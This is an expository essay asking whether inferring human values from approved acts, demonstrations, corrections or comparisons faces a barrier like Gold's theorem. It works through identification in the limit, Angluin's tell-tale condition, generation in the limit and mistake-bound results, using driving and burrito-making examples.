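# Does Learning Human Values from Demonstrations Face a Gold-Style Barrier?

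## Gold's theorem and the problem of inferring values

Gold's theorem is a result in the mathematical theory of learning, published by E. Mark Gold in his 1967 paper "Language Identification in the Limit". Roughly, it shows that a learner who sees only correct sentences of an unknown language may never settle on the right language, however many sentences it sees, if the range of possible languages has a certain common structure. Value learning is a newer project in artificial intelligence, in which designers have a machine infer its aim from human behaviour instead of writing the aim down themselves.

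Learning a grammar and learning human values from demonstrations look alike. In both, a learner sees acceptable examples (grammatical sentences, acceptable acts) and few or none labeled wrong, and must infer a rule that reaches far beyond them. This raises the question of whether a machine that learns human values from demonstrations faces the obstacle Gold found.

No published theorem appears to settle the matter. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) raises the possibility that human values are unlearnable because the examples and computing time needed might grow too fast for any real machine. It offers no proof, and Gold's obstacle is different, since his learner has unlimited time. Applying his theorem to values therefore requires deciding what corresponds to the language, the sentences and the lesson.

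### Gold's setting

Gold defines a language as a set of strings, which are finite sequences of symbols from a fixed alphabet. The strings in the set are the sentences of the language. This definition can cover more than syntax. As Johnson (2004) points out in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, the strings can carry as much information as one likes, including the meaning of an utterance and the circumstances in which it was made. A string could equally describe an act in its context.

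The learner knows in advance a class of possible languages, called the hypothesis class, one of which is the target. It then receives an endless sequence of sentences from the target, in any order and with any number of repeats, as long as every sentence of the target appears at least once. After each sentence, the learner names a language from the class, but it is never told whether the guess is right.

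In the lecture notes *Language Identification in the Limit*, Shafer (2021) illustrates the procedure with a game about sets of numbers. The teacher announces that 6 is in the set, and the learner guesses the set containing only 6. After 18, the learner switches to the multiples of 6, and 60 fits that guess. The next number, 14, is not a multiple of 6, so the learner switches to the even numbers. If that is the teacher's set, no later example will change the guess.

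The learner succeeds if it makes only finitely many wrong guesses. If g(x₁, …, xₙ) is its guess after n sentences, then it succeeds on a presentation x₁, x₂, … of the language L when there is some number N such that g(x₁, …, xₙ) = L for every n ≥ N. The learner need not detect when it has passed N. A class of languages is *learnable in the limit* if a single learner succeeds on every complete presentation of every language in the class.

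Gold considered two ways of presenting examples to a learner. In the first, which he called a text, the learner sees only strings that belong to the target language. In the second, which he called an informant, the learner eventually sees every possible string, each labelled as belonging to the language or not.

Part of the motivation came from children. In *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari (2025) describe a child as hearing a great many correct sentences, while adults seldom point out incorrect ones. Researchers now dispute whether this is true of real children, and *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) cites research on either side. A similar dispute arises over values, about how much of what people show a machine indicates only what is right and how much indicates what is wrong.

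### The theorem

Gold proved that a class of languages is not learnable in the limit from positive examples if it contains every finite language over some alphabet and at least one infinite language.

The condition is easy to meet. Gold reports in the abstract of his 1967 paper (reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography) that positive examples are not enough even for the regular languages. These are the simplest standard family in computer science, and a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise any one of them. Labelled examples are enough for the regular languages and for the much richer context-sensitive languages.

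How far labels help depends on what counts as a learner. If any function from examples to guesses counts, labelled examples are enough to learn every countable class, meaning any class whose members can be put in a numbered list. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) state the result in this form in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*. Gold required the learner to be a computer program, and some countable classes cannot be learned by any program, even from labelled examples. The table gives his results, as Johnson sets them out, for programs that must cope with arbitrary presentations.

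| Hypothesis class | Positive examples only | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| All finite languages | Learnable | Learnable |
| All finite languages and one infinite regular language | Not learnable | Learnable |
| Regular languages | Not learnable | Learnable |
| Context-sensitive languages | Not learnable | Learnable |
| Primitive recursive languages (a program can decide membership using only loops whose length it fixes in advance) | Not learnable | Learnable |
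| Recursive languages (some program can decide membership) | Not learnable | Not learnable |

Gold's theorem establishes the difference between the first row and the second. If all the candidate languages are finite, a learner can simply guess the exact set of sentences seen so far, and the guess will be permanently correct once every sentence in the language has appeared. If one infinite language is added to the finite ones, no strategy works, because a learner who has settled on a language that is too large will never see a positive example that contradicts it.

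### Classes, worst cases and exact success

Johnson wrote his paper because psychologists, linguists and philosophers kept drawing unsupported conclusions from Gold's theorem. Much of his criticism applies equally to using the theorem to draw conclusions about values.

Gold's theorem is about classes of languages. Any single language is learnable, because a learner that always guesses that language is right from the start. So we can't say whether human values are learnable in Gold's sense until we specify which other values the learner must distinguish them from. The difficulty comes from how the candidate languages overlap, not from how complicated they are or how many there are. Johnson gives the example of an infinite class in which no two languages share a sentence, so a single sentence identifies the target. A small change in the overlap can make a learnable class unlearnable. Shafer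 takes the class of all sets that contain every natural number except one. A learner can learn this class by always guessing that the missing number is the smallest one it has not yet seen. Adding the full set of natural numbers makes the class unlearnable.

The theorem also covers every learner, including one that prefers simple hypotheses or notices when an expected sentence fails to appear. These traits are often suggested as ways past the obstacle, but neither is enough. Shrinking the class can help, but not searching the same class in a better order.

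Gold's theorem also requires the learner to succeed on every complete presentation, including one that an adversary has arranged to mislead it. Johnson thinks this makes the theorem much less relevant to psychology, since children need to learn only in normal surroundings. He compares it with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which puts some truths of arithmetic beyond any calculator but doesn't matter to people who build calculators. He has a point, but drawing the examples at random does not by itself remove the obstacle. Charikar and colleagues describe a version in which the examples are independent random draws from some probability distribution on the target language. If a class is not learnable in the limit, no learner for it can guarantee that its error probability falls to zero at any rate, however slow. The learner does not know the distribution, which may be an unhelpful one. A stricter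 limit on how the examples are generated does help. Gold found that if a sufficiently simple program generates the presentation, and the learner may name a language by giving a program that lists its sentences, even the class of all languages that a program can list becomes learnable.

Finally, the learner must identify the language exactly, so a guess that is wrong about a single sentence counts as wrong. However, the learner can take as long as it likes. Johnson shows that almost nothing would be learnable with a fixed deadline, because if two languages share a sentence, that sentence could be repeated until the deadline passes, leaving the learner no basis for choosing between them. A child, by contrast, only needs to learn something close enough to the language around her, but she has to do it in a few years (Johnson quotes an estimate of about 4.3 million sentences).

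### Value learning

Suppose engineers want a car to drive the way a good driver would. The standard formal model describes this problem using states and actions. A *state* is a situation, including details such as the car's position and speed, the colour of the traffic lights and the presence of a child at the kerb. An *action* is something the driver can do in that situation, such as brake, steer or wait. A *policy* π is a rule that gives the agent's action π(s) for each state s. A *reward function* R gives a numerical score R(s, a) to taking action a in state s. It represents what the agent values, such as arriving soon and, above all, hurting nobody.

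Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a policy that earns the highest expected total reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) starts from observed behaviour, typically a record of which actions somebody took in which states, and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

One reason to infer the driver's goals rather than copy the driver is that imitation at best matches human performance, as *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay from a series on the subject, observes. A machine that knew what the driver was trying to achieve could achieve it better than the driver does, and could keep pursuing it on roads the driver never saw. The engineers could instead write the reward function themselves, but the essay is pessimistic about that because even small errors in a specification can lead to bad results. It uses "ambitious value learning" to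 mean using behaviour to learn a function that captures what humans care about in general, well enough that a machine far more capable than a human could safely maximise it.

The essay comes close to Gold's setting by assuming a learner with unlimited computing power and unlimited data, including the power to place a person in any simulated situation, with false memories if need be, and watch what happens. The question is then what the learner could in principle infer from behaviour. The author is less strict than Gold about exactness, and allows in the discussion beneath the essay that a function close to the right one might still give a very good future. How close it must be is a hard question, and Gold's theorem doesn't help answer it because it counts every miss as a failure.

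There is also some doubt about whether people have definite values to learn, since they contradict themselves and no single reward function fits everything they do. The essay's author replies that one could in theory rank all possible courses of action and pick a reward function that makes the best of them optimal, though a reader objects that nobody has defined "best". *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and argues against treating human preferences, from which reward functions are usually derived, as the foundation of AI alignment. For simplicity, most of what follows assumes that there is something definite to learn. If the learner fails even under that assumption, muddled values are not the cause.

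### What the learner gets to see

So far "behaviour" has covered several kinds of evidence, but whether value learning faces a Gold-style barrier depends on which kind the learner observes. A driving lesson includes an example of each.

An *approved act* is one that somebody has marked as acceptable. For example, a driving instructor nods when the pupil has parked, but doesn't judge manoeuvres the pupil never tried. A sequence of approved acts is the closest equivalent to Gold's positive examples, because every item belongs to the set of acceptable acts and no act is ever marked unacceptable.

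A *demonstration* is an act that somebody chose, as when a driving instructor takes the wheel while the pupil watches. In one way it is more informative than approval, because the instructor passed over other actions, and if she was trying to drive well, the one she took was presumably at least as good as the rest. But people sometimes choose badly, so a demonstration can include mistakes, such as a missed exit. A demonstration also does not show that the alternatives were bad, since there may have been other good ways through the junction.

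When the instructor stamps on the dual-control brake, she makes a *correction* by replacing the pupil's act with another. The pupil learns that what he was doing was worse than stopping, and it may have been unacceptable. If it was unacceptable, the correction works as a labelled example of what not to do.

A *comparison* ranks two things. For example, a passenger driven home by two routes says that she preferred the second, though both may have been fine or both terrifying. Comparisons matter a good deal in practice because developers commonly train language models on people's preferences between answers. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises this practice for putting preferences in the place of values.

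Small differences in the form of the evidence can determine whether learning is possible. Li and colleagues study a learner that receives pairs of items and knows only that exactly one item in each pair belongs to the target. If the target is one of two infinite sets with no members in common, a single positive example would identify it. But if each pair contains one item from each set, the same endless stream of pairs fits both sets, and the learner can never tell which is the target. They note that a comparison with a direction, such as "x is better than y", is yet another kind of signal.

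One more argument hangs over the subject. The *small-target argument* holds that human values take so much information to specify that they occupy only a minute part of the space of goals a machine could end up with. A learning process, it concludes, is therefore unlikely to arrive at them. It is tempting to treat Gold's theorem as the mathematical proof of this, and whether it is one has to wait until the following questions have answers:

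1. Can a learner that sees only approved acts settle on the rule that divides the permitted from the forbidden?
2. If it cannot, can it still find new acceptable acts without knowing the rule?
3. What do demonstrations reveal about a reward function, and what do they leave open however many there are?
4. Can behaviour alone separate what people value from the mistakes they make in pursuing it?
5. How much do corrections and labelled failures change?
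6. What do comparisons between outcomes add?
7. Which prior assumptions about people would make their values learnable?
8. Does any of this support the small-target argument?

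## Learning what is permitted from approved acts alone

Suppose a machine must learn which acts people permit by seeing only acts they have approved. The acts are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. The machine knows that people permit either every act or every act except one, but it doesn't know whether there is an exception or, if so, which act it is. For a learner driver, act 1 could be reversing into a narrow bay, act 2 overtaking a tractor, and the exception, if there is one, passing a stopped school bus.

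Let E be the rule that permits every act, and let Eₙ be the rule that permits every act except act n. The hypothesis class consists of E, E₁, E₂, E₃ and so on. As in Gold's setting, the learner sees a complete presentation of the true rule and must settle on it. If the true rule is E₃, the presentation might begin 1, 2, 4, 5, and act 3 would never appear.

These are Shafer's sets with acts in place of numbers. The argument below adapts Gold's theorem, and nobody seems to have published it as a theorem about human values. Gold's theorem doesn't apply directly, because it requires a class that contains every finite set and this class contains none. But the reasoning is the same, and a later theorem by Dana Angluin covers both cases.

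Perhaps the closest published result comes from Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos (2026), in *Safe Language Generation in the Limit*. Their learner sees examples of a target language and of a harmful language, which may overlap, and has to identify the strings that belong only to the target. They prove that for every learner there are collections of languages on which it fails. In their construction the target language contains every string, so the only difficulty is identifying the harmful language from examples of its members alone. They study the safety of language models and don't discuss learning values from behaviour.

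### Why every learner fails somewhere

For any learner that succeeds when E is true, there is some finite sequence of acts after which it guesses E and keeps guessing E whatever acts follow. Theorists call this a *locking sequence*. If g is the learner and σ is the sequence, then g(σ) = E, and g(στ) = E for every finite sequence τ of further acts, where στ means σ followed by τ.

A locking sequence must exist. If there were none, then after any finite sequence of acts, the learner would either already be guessing something other than E or a teacher could make it do so by showing more acts. The teacher could therefore show act 1 and continue until the learner guesses something other than E, then do the same with act 2, act 3, and so on forever. Her sequence would contain every act, making it a complete presentation of E, yet the learner would guess wrongly infinitely often. This contradicts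 the assumption that the learner succeeds when E is true.

The locking sequence is finite, so some act n does not appear in it. If the true rule is Eₙ, the locking sequence followed by every act except n is a complete presentation of that rule. A learner shown this presentation settles on E by the end of the locking sequence and never changes its answer, so it never learns Eₙ. Therefore, no learner succeeds on the whole class.

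For example, a learner might decide that everything is permitted once it has seen a million different approved acts. After any such million, it never changes its conclusion, so it fails if an act outside that million is forbidden. Raising the threshold to a billion only changes which forbidden acts make it fail.

The learner's designer has some choice about which rule the learner fails to learn. A cautious learner could follow Shafer's strategy and always guess that the forbidden act is the lowest-numbered one it has not yet seen. It then fails only if the true rule is E, in which case it keeps changing its guess forever, wrongly forbidding only one act at a time. Under the other rules, it can be dangerously wrong before it reaches the right answer. If act 1,000 is the exception and the acts arrive in numerical order, the learner treats act 1,000 as permitted until it has seen the first 999.

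The learner fails because it only ever sees a finite part of the sequence, where a forbidden act looks the same as a permitted act that hasn't come up yet. The whole infinite sequence would be enough to identify the rule, since act n eventually appears if E is true and never appears if Eₙ is true.

### Angluin's tell-tale condition

In 1980 Angluin worked out exactly which classes avoid this problem. Her condition uses finite sets of examples that keep the learner from guessing too large a rule. A *tell-tale set* for a rule L is a finite set T of acts permitted by L, such that no other rule in the class permits everything in T while permitting only acts that L permits. In symbols, no rule L′ in the class satisfies T ⊆ L′ ⊊ L.

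Once a learner has seen all of T, it can safely guess L, because it will eventually discover the mistake if L is wrong. If the true rule is instead L′, then L′ is not strictly smaller than L, so it permits some act that L forbids, and the learner will eventually see that act. Without a tell-tale set, the true rule could permit only some of the acts that the guess permits, and then every act the learner sees would fit the wrong rule.

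*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) restates Angluin's theorem that a class of rules is learnable in the limit from positive examples if and only if it satisfies her condition. If the learner can be any function, the condition is that every rule in the class has a tell-tale set. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) explains that if the learner has to be a computer program, there must also be a procedure that lists the members of each tell-tale set, although it need not indicate when a list is complete. The learner can then go through the rules in a fixed order and guess the first one that permits everything seen so far and whose tell-tale members listed so far have all appeared in the examples.

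In the running example, any single act that Eₙ permits is a tell-tale set for Eₙ, because every other rule in the class permits act n and so cannot be strictly smaller than Eₙ. But E has no tell-tale set, which makes the whole class unlearnable. Any finite set T leaves out some act n, so Eₙ permits everything in T and is strictly smaller than E.

Tell-tale sets are closely connected to the earlier proof. If a learner succeeds on a whole class, the acts in its locking sequence for a rule form a tell-tale set for that rule. Otherwise some smaller rule would permit all of those acts, and the learner would keep guessing the larger rule when the smaller one was true. Lange and colleagues credit Blum and Blum with discovering locking sequences.

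Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, call learnability in Gold's setting "brittle" because deleting one string from the set of possible strings can destroy it. Suppose we add to the running example an act 0 that is permitted under E and forbidden under every other rule. The set containing only act 0 is then a tell-tale set for E, and we can fix the cautious learner by making it switch to E as soon as act 0 appears. Without act 0, the class is unlearnable. For human values, such an act would be one that people approve of only if they object to nothing else, and it is hard to think of an example.

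### What the proof needs

The proof needs infinitely many acts that might be the exception. If there are only N acts, the learner can guess that the exception is the lowest-numbered act it has not yet seen, then switch to E once all N have appeared. This works whichever rule is true. The limit that matters is on the number of rules, so there could be infinitely many acts as long as only the first thousand might be the exception. Acts 1 to 1,000 would then form a tell-tale set for E. *Generation from Noisy Examples* (2025) restates Gold's result that every class with finitely many languages is learnable.

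The proof also requires that the learner not know whether any act is forbidden. If it knows that people forbid exactly one act, E drops out of the class and the cautious learner always succeeds. Lange and colleagues give this class, with strings instead of acts, as an example of one that is learnable even though no finite set of examples is enough to identify the rule. However many acts of Eₙ the learner has seen, some other rule permits them all and forbids something that Eₙ permits. The cautious learner also succeeds if it knows that people forbid exactly k acts, for any fixed k, because it can suspect the k lowest-numbered acts that it has not seen.

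Nobody seriously thinks that people permit everything, so a learner could rule out E from the start. The analogy would still hold, because knowing that something is forbidden is not enough to identify the rule. Suppose the learner knows that people forbid either one act or two. Then E₁ has no tell-tale set, because any finite set of acts that it permits also fits a rule that forbids act 1 and some other act not in the set. The learner needs to know how many acts people forbid, and nobody can supply that number for human values.

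More generally, suppose that whenever the class contains a rule, it also contains every rule made by forbidding one more act. Then no rule that permits infinitely many acts has a tell-tale set, because for any finite set of its acts the learner has seen, the class contains a stricter rule that permits all of them and forbids one of the others. This seems the most plausible form of the analogy, because it requires only that one further exception always be possible, not that anyone take E seriously.

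### How well value learning fits

Whether one further exception is always possible depends on which rules the designers allow as candidates. Angluin showed that even an infinite class is learnable if each example belongs to only finitely many of its members, a property called finite thickness. An infinite class of plausible moral codes would almost certainly lack this property, since nearly all of them permit drinking a glass of water. But some classes without finite thickness are still learnable, so this one may be too.

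Small details of how a class is defined can also determine whether it is learnable. Angluin studied patterns made by joining blocks of letters and repeating some of them. The class of languages these patterns describe is learnable from positive examples if every repeated block must occur at least once, but not if a repeated block may be missing and the alphabet has at least two letters. Nobody has described the possible human values nearly this precisely, so there is no straightforward way to check them against Angluin's condition.

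Limiting how much detail goes into the description of an act would make the class finite, which helps the learner in theory but may not help much in practice. Suppose 100 yes-or-no facts describe an act and its circumstances. There are then 2¹⁰⁰ possible acts, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. If any one of them might be the exception, the learner can't rule out an exception until it has seen them all, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion acts per second. A finite class helps only if it is also small, or if the rules are related so that one act settles the status of many others.

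The order of the examples is a more promising difference. People who teach a machine are not usually trying to defeat it, and an agreed order can remove the obstacle completely. If the teacher promises to show the permitted acts in numerical order without repeats, the learner can guess E until a number is missing. When act 8 follows act 6, it knows that act 7 is forbidden. Ordinary behaviour doesn't follow such an order, because people do things when the occasion arises. A driver who has never reversed down a motorway slip road may disapprove of it, or may never have missed an exit. Random examples fall somewhere between a malicious order and an agreed one, and what the learner can learn from them depends on what it may assume about how often each act comes up.

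Gold's demand for exact success is also stricter than most people would want. In the running example, a learner that always guesses E is wrong about at most one act out of infinitely many. A designer could reasonably accept that if the exception were a breach of parking etiquette, but not if it were driving into a crowd. So relaxing the demand for exactness helps only if the remaining errors do little harm, and the learner can't tell from approved acts how much harm an error would do. A designer might also ask for less by having the machine find acceptable acts without identifying the rule.

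Another way to limit the damage is to have the learner always choose the smallest rule that fits what it has seen, which Lange and colleagues call the subset principle. However, a program can learn some classes only if it sometimes guesses too large a rule along the way, so banning such guesses would make those classes unlearnable. *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, an online essay about AI safety, illustrates a practical drawback with a machine that makes burritos. The machine has files that record the position of every atom in some ordinary burritos, and its designers want it to stay close to those examples in case an unusual burrito turns out to be dangerous. The essay concedes that the machine could end up able to make only near-copies, because it cannot tell which departures from the examples are safe.

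Gold's learner is not allowed to ask whether a string belongs to the target set, as Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) point out in *Language Generation in the Limit*. A real machine could ask whether an act is permitted, and people could answer with reasons. If a driving instructor says that overtaking the tractor was fine because the road ahead was clear, her reason also suggests that overtaking on a blind bend would be wrong.

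Richer evidence of this sort can make a large difference in theory. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (2025) sets out to prove that a very broad class of functions, those that a computer can compute on at least some inputs, is learnable in the limit if the learner observes the computation itself. The closest thing in a driving lesson would be an instructor who thinks aloud, but the comparison is loose because what people say about their reasons may be incomplete or wrong, whereas a record of a computation shows the steps the machine actually took.

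So far, the differences between Gold's setting and real value learning have mostly favoured the learner. But Gold also assumes a complete presentation, in which every permitted act eventually appears, and we can't assume that about human behaviour. People leave most permitted acts undone, do some only in private, and cannot do others until somebody invents the necessary technology.

Incomplete evidence can make even an easy class unlearnable. Kleinberg and Wei consider the class in which exactly one number is missing, which is learnable from complete presentations. If the missing number is odd and the learner sees only even numbers, it cannot determine which number is missing. The cautious learner can even settle permanently on a wrong answer. Suppose that people forbid act 7, and that they permit act 4 but never do it. After seeing acts 1, 2 and 3, the learner guesses that act 4 is the forbidden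 one, and no later example corrects this. It therefore wrongly forbids act 4 and permits act 7.

Mistakes in the examples also hurt the learner. Gold assumes that every example belongs to the target set, and theorists who study language models often make the same assumption. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, do not count a false statement as a hallucination if the model learned it from an error in its training data. Setting such errors aside is reasonable for language, but it is harder to do when a machine learns values, because people do things they regret and approve of things they later condemn. *The Specification Trap* (2025) lists several things that could lie behind the same recorded choice, including deep commitment, a passing whim, conformity and a misunderstanding of the options.

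A single mistake in the data can make an easy class unlearnable. Suppose again that people forbid exactly one act, but that they may do it once by accident, and the learner sees it among the approved acts. Now suppose the learner sees acts 1, 2, 3 and so on, each once. The forbidden act could be act 3, done by accident, but it could equally be act 5 or any other, so no learner can tell which act is forbidden. If accidents were rarer than deliberate acts, counting repeats might help, but the learner would first have to know something about how often people make such mistakes.

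Missing and mistaken acts therefore cause a different kind of failure from the one Gold found. In his setting, the whole infinite sequence would reveal the rule, but the learner fails because it has to guess from a finite part. When the sequence can omit permitted acts or include forbidden ones, two different rules can produce exactly the same sequence, and even someone who saw all of it could not tell which rule was true. This can happen in a class of only two rules, where Gold's obstacle never arises.

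## Finding acceptable acts without identifying the rule

Gold's learner has to identify the rule, but a machine that works for people may only need to act acceptably. A visitor to a foreign country can eat politely for years without being able to list everything her hosts would find rude. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan formalize this weaker requirement as a learning problem, and their result is almost the opposite of Gold's.

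As before, the learner knows the candidate rules and sees a complete presentation of the true one. Each rule must now permit infinitely many acts, so that the learner never runs out of new ones. After the example at each step t, the learner proposes an act aₜ instead of naming a rule, and nobody tells it whether the act was acceptable. The learner succeeds if, from some step on, aₜ always belongs to K and never to Sₜ, where K is the set of acts that the true rule permits and Sₜ is the set of acts shown by step t. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call this *generation in the limit* and prove that a single algorithm achieves it for every countable class of such rules.

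Countability is a mild condition, because every rule that anyone could write in a finite text fits on one numbered list. A stronger assumption is that the learner has a list containing the true rule and can check whether each candidate permits any given act.

In the running example, the learner only needs to propose, each time, an act numbered above every act it has seen or already proposed. If people forbid act n, the learner will never propose n once the teacher has shown an act above it. The learner never finds out what n is, or even whether people forbid anything. It breaks the rule at most once, since it never proposes the same act twice.

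This strategy works just as well if people forbid any finite number of acts, even though no learner can identify every rule in that class. But real prohibitions usually cover infinitely many acts, such as all the ways of driving into a crowd. If people forbade every even-numbered act, a learner that saw act 7 and proposed act 8 would be wrong, and it could keep making the same kind of mistake forever.

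### How the general algorithm works

An obvious method is to go through the list of candidates in order, proposing acts that the current candidate permits and moving on when an example contradicts it. This method can fail to reach the true rule even though the rule is on the list. If an earlier candidate permits everything the true rule permits and more, the learner never moves past it, just as in Gold's setting, because no example contradicts it.

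Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm favors narrower rules. They call a candidate rule *critical* if it fits all the examples so far and permits only acts that every earlier fitting candidate also permits. Each critical candidate therefore permits only acts that the earlier critical ones permit. At step t, the learner considers the first t candidates, takes the last critical one, and proposes a new act that this candidate permits.

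Suppose the true rule is number z on the list, so only finitely many candidates come before it. Any earlier candidate that forbids an act the true rule permits drops out when the teacher shows that act. Eventually every remaining earlier candidate permits everything the true rule permits, so the true rule is critical from then on. The last critical candidate is then either the true rule or a narrower one nested inside it, so the learner can safely follow it.

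In the running example, with the candidates in the order E, E₁, E₂, …, the algorithm behaves much like the cautious learner. Suppose it has seen acts 1, 2 and 4 and has gone far enough down the list to consider E₃. The critical candidates are E and E₃, so it avoids act 3 and proposes act 5. If E is true, all its proposals are acceptable, even though it never settles on the right rule. If E₅ is true, act 5 is a mistake, but the algorithm stops making such mistakes soon after it has seen acts 1 to 4.

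Random examples work well for generation, though they don't remove the barrier to identifying the rule. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that every countable class has a generation algorithm whose probability of error falls exponentially with the number of independent random examples, at a rate that depends on the distribution they come from.

### Safe but narrow

The algorithm may switch to narrower and narrower rules as it runs. Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge in their conclusion that it achieves validity by implicitly giving up breadth, and they ask whether every successful method must do the same.

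Suppose the candidate rules are E and, for each number n, a stricter rule that permits the first n acts and after that only the odd-numbered ones. A learner that keeps to odd-numbered acts never breaks the rule, but if E is true it leaves out half of what people permit. Suppose instead that a learner has seen acts 1 to 1,000 and tries to include every permitted act. If it includes the later even-numbered acts, it will break the rule infinitely often when the stricter rule with n = 1,000 is true, and if it excludes them, it will miss infinitely many permitted acts when E is true. The same problem arises after any finite number of examples.

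Kalavasis and colleagues show that Gold's obstacle also applies to full breadth, which requires a learner's possible outputs to eventually match the permitted acts exactly. Full breadth is impossible whenever identifying the rule is. If a learner achieved it, somebody could compare the learner's possible outputs with each candidate rule on longer and longer lists of acts, and the first candidate that kept agreeing would be the true rule. The proof requires that a program can decide whether the learner might produce a given output, which holds for language models that build text one piece at a time. Allowing the learner to miss finitely many permitted acts doesn't help if its range of outputs must eventually stop changing. Adding examples of forbidden acts makes full breadth possible for every countable class of rules.

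Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, require slightly less of the learner. In their version, the examples stop at some point and the learner continues without them. It may make finitely many mistakes, but its outputs and the teacher's examples must together cover everything permitted. They prove that there are countable classes for which no learner of any kind can do even this. But it is possible for some classes that no learner can identify, and they give the exact condition for when it is, a weakened form of Angluin's.

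The running example is one of these classes. A machine that works through every act in order covers everything people permit and breaks the rule at most once. This counts as success under Charikar and Pabbaraju's definition, but the one mistake could be passing the stopped school bus.

Partial breadth is easier to get. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, report that Kleinberg and Mullainathan's original algorithm can cover a vanishingly small share of the target, while a later one by Kleinberg and Wei covers at least half of it for every countable class. Half is the best guarantee possible because the learner gets no credit for acts the teacher shows, and these may make up the other half. The share depends on listing the acts in a fixed order and counts them all equally, so the missing acts could include the ones people care about most.

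### How many examples it takes

A machine could avoid early mistakes by watching long enough before it acts. This works in principle for finite classes. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for each one, there is some number of distinct examples after which the learner can keep producing permitted acts forever.

No such number exists for identification, even with two candidates. Suppose people permit either every act or only the even-numbered ones. The teacher can show even-numbered acts for as long as she likes, and the learner will not know whether the odd ones are permitted too. But the learner can propose even-numbered acts from the start and be right under both rules.

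The difficult cases are pairs of rules that both permit a large but finite number of the same acts. If two rules share exactly d permitted acts, the teacher can show all d of them, and any new act will then break at least one of the rules. The learner therefore needs d + 1 examples before it can be sure of acting correctly.

Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in a paper also called *Language Generation in the Limit*, show that d can be very large even when the rules are short. One of their examples uses strings made from n numbered symbols. The first language allows each odd-numbered symbol at most once and requires each even-numbered symbol at least once, and the second does the reverse. Both languages are infinite, but they share only the n! strings that use every symbol exactly once. With 20 symbols, a learner may therefore need more than 2.4 × 10¹⁸ examples.

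Other families can require more examples. For regular languages, the number can be as large as 2 to the power nᴺ, where N is the number of candidates and n grows with the size of their descriptions. If n is 10 and N is 4, that is 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. For two context-free languages (a family that includes nested structures such as matching brackets), no program can calculate from the grammars how many examples are enough. Arenas and colleagues prove this by building pairs of grammars from computer programs. If a program halts after t steps, the two languages share 2ᵗ strings, so a general method for bounding the overlap could also be used to determine which programs halt, which is impossible. Even the pattern languages that Angluin proved learnable can require exponentially many examples.

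These are worst cases, in which the teacher shows all the uninformative examples first. Nobody has shown that human values resemble these cases. A similar problem could arise if two moral outlooks agreed about nearly everything people ordinarily do but disagreed about what only a very powerful machine could do. Ordinary examples might then take a long time to distinguish them.

In the infinite running example, watching before acting doesn't protect the learner, because any act it hasn't seen may be the forbidden one. The learner will eventually get things right, but no fixed number of examples guarantees that its next new act is safe.

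### How many errors it makes

The date of the last mistake is a poor measure of harm, since a learner could make one mistake or a million by then. Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026), in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, count the mistakes instead. If two rules share d acts, a learner that chooses only shared acts until they run out makes at most one mistake, though possibly very late.

For a finite class of N candidate rules, there is an algorithm that makes at most log₂ N mistakes, rounded down. That is at most 19 mistakes for a million candidates and 29 for a billion. The algorithm starts by giving every candidate a weight of 1. At each step, it proposes the new act whose permitting candidates have the greatest total weight. When the teacher shows her next act, the algorithm discards the candidates that forbid it and doubles the weight of any remaining candidate that forbids the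 act the algorithm proposed.

The bound holds because each mistake doubles the true rule's weight, while the total weight never rises. The algorithm doubles the weight of candidates that permit only the teacher's act, and the true rule is among them whenever the learner makes a mistake. It discards candidates that permit only the learner's act. The learner chose the act whose permitting candidates had the most total weight, so the discarded candidates weigh at least as much as the doubling adds. After k mistakes the true rule weighs 2ᵏ, which cannot exceed the initial total of N. The learner therefore makes at most log₂ N mistakes, even though it never finds out which proposals were mistakes.

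This is the best possible bound that depends only on N, because for every N a teacher can force that many mistakes on some class. For finite classes, the algorithm also makes its last mistake as early as any algorithm can guarantee. Kleinberg and colleagues adapted the method from research on learning from correct demonstrations, and their version also gives that research its first bounds on the number of mistakes for infinite lists of reward functions.

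If the class is infinite and the true rule is number i on the list, a version of the algorithm makes at most about 3 log₂ i + 1 mistakes. For the millionth candidate, that is at most about 60. But an algorithm can't always both make few mistakes and stop making them early. Charikar and Pabbaraju had found an algorithm that makes its last mistake within a number of distinct examples that depends on the true rule but not on the order of the examples. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that on some classes, any algorithm that matches this guarantee must make a number of mistakes proportional to i.

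The bounds count every mistake equally, although sixty mistakes would be a very good record for a machine learning table manners and one could be too many for a machine that controls a power station. They also hold only if learning continues after each mistake, which it may not if the mistake destroys something or removes people's ability to intervene. To make no mistakes from the outset, the learner would have to choose only acts that every remaining candidate permits. There may be many of these, such as drinking a glass of water, but possibly none that are useful. In the running example, the only such acts are those the teacher has already shown.

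### Staying close to what people do

Jessica Taylor's proposal in *Learning a concept using only positive examples* deals with the size of mistakes instead of their number. Her burrito machine first learns a probability distribution b, which describes how likely ordinary cooking is to produce each possible burrito. The machine may not be able to make all of these, so it uses some other distribution f to choose what to make. Taylor measures the distance between the two in "bits of unnaturalness":

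u = log₂ maxₓ f(x)/b(x)

If u is 3, no burrito is more than eight times as likely to come from the machine as from ordinary cooking, so the machine's expected harm is at most eight times that of ordinary cooking. In general, the limit is 2ᵘ times. This holds for any measure of harm that is never negative, so the designers don't need to know which burritos are dangerous. If the machine could make only burritos containing hostile nanomachines, u would be enormous, because ordinary cooking almost never produces such burritos. The designers could then refuse to run the machine.

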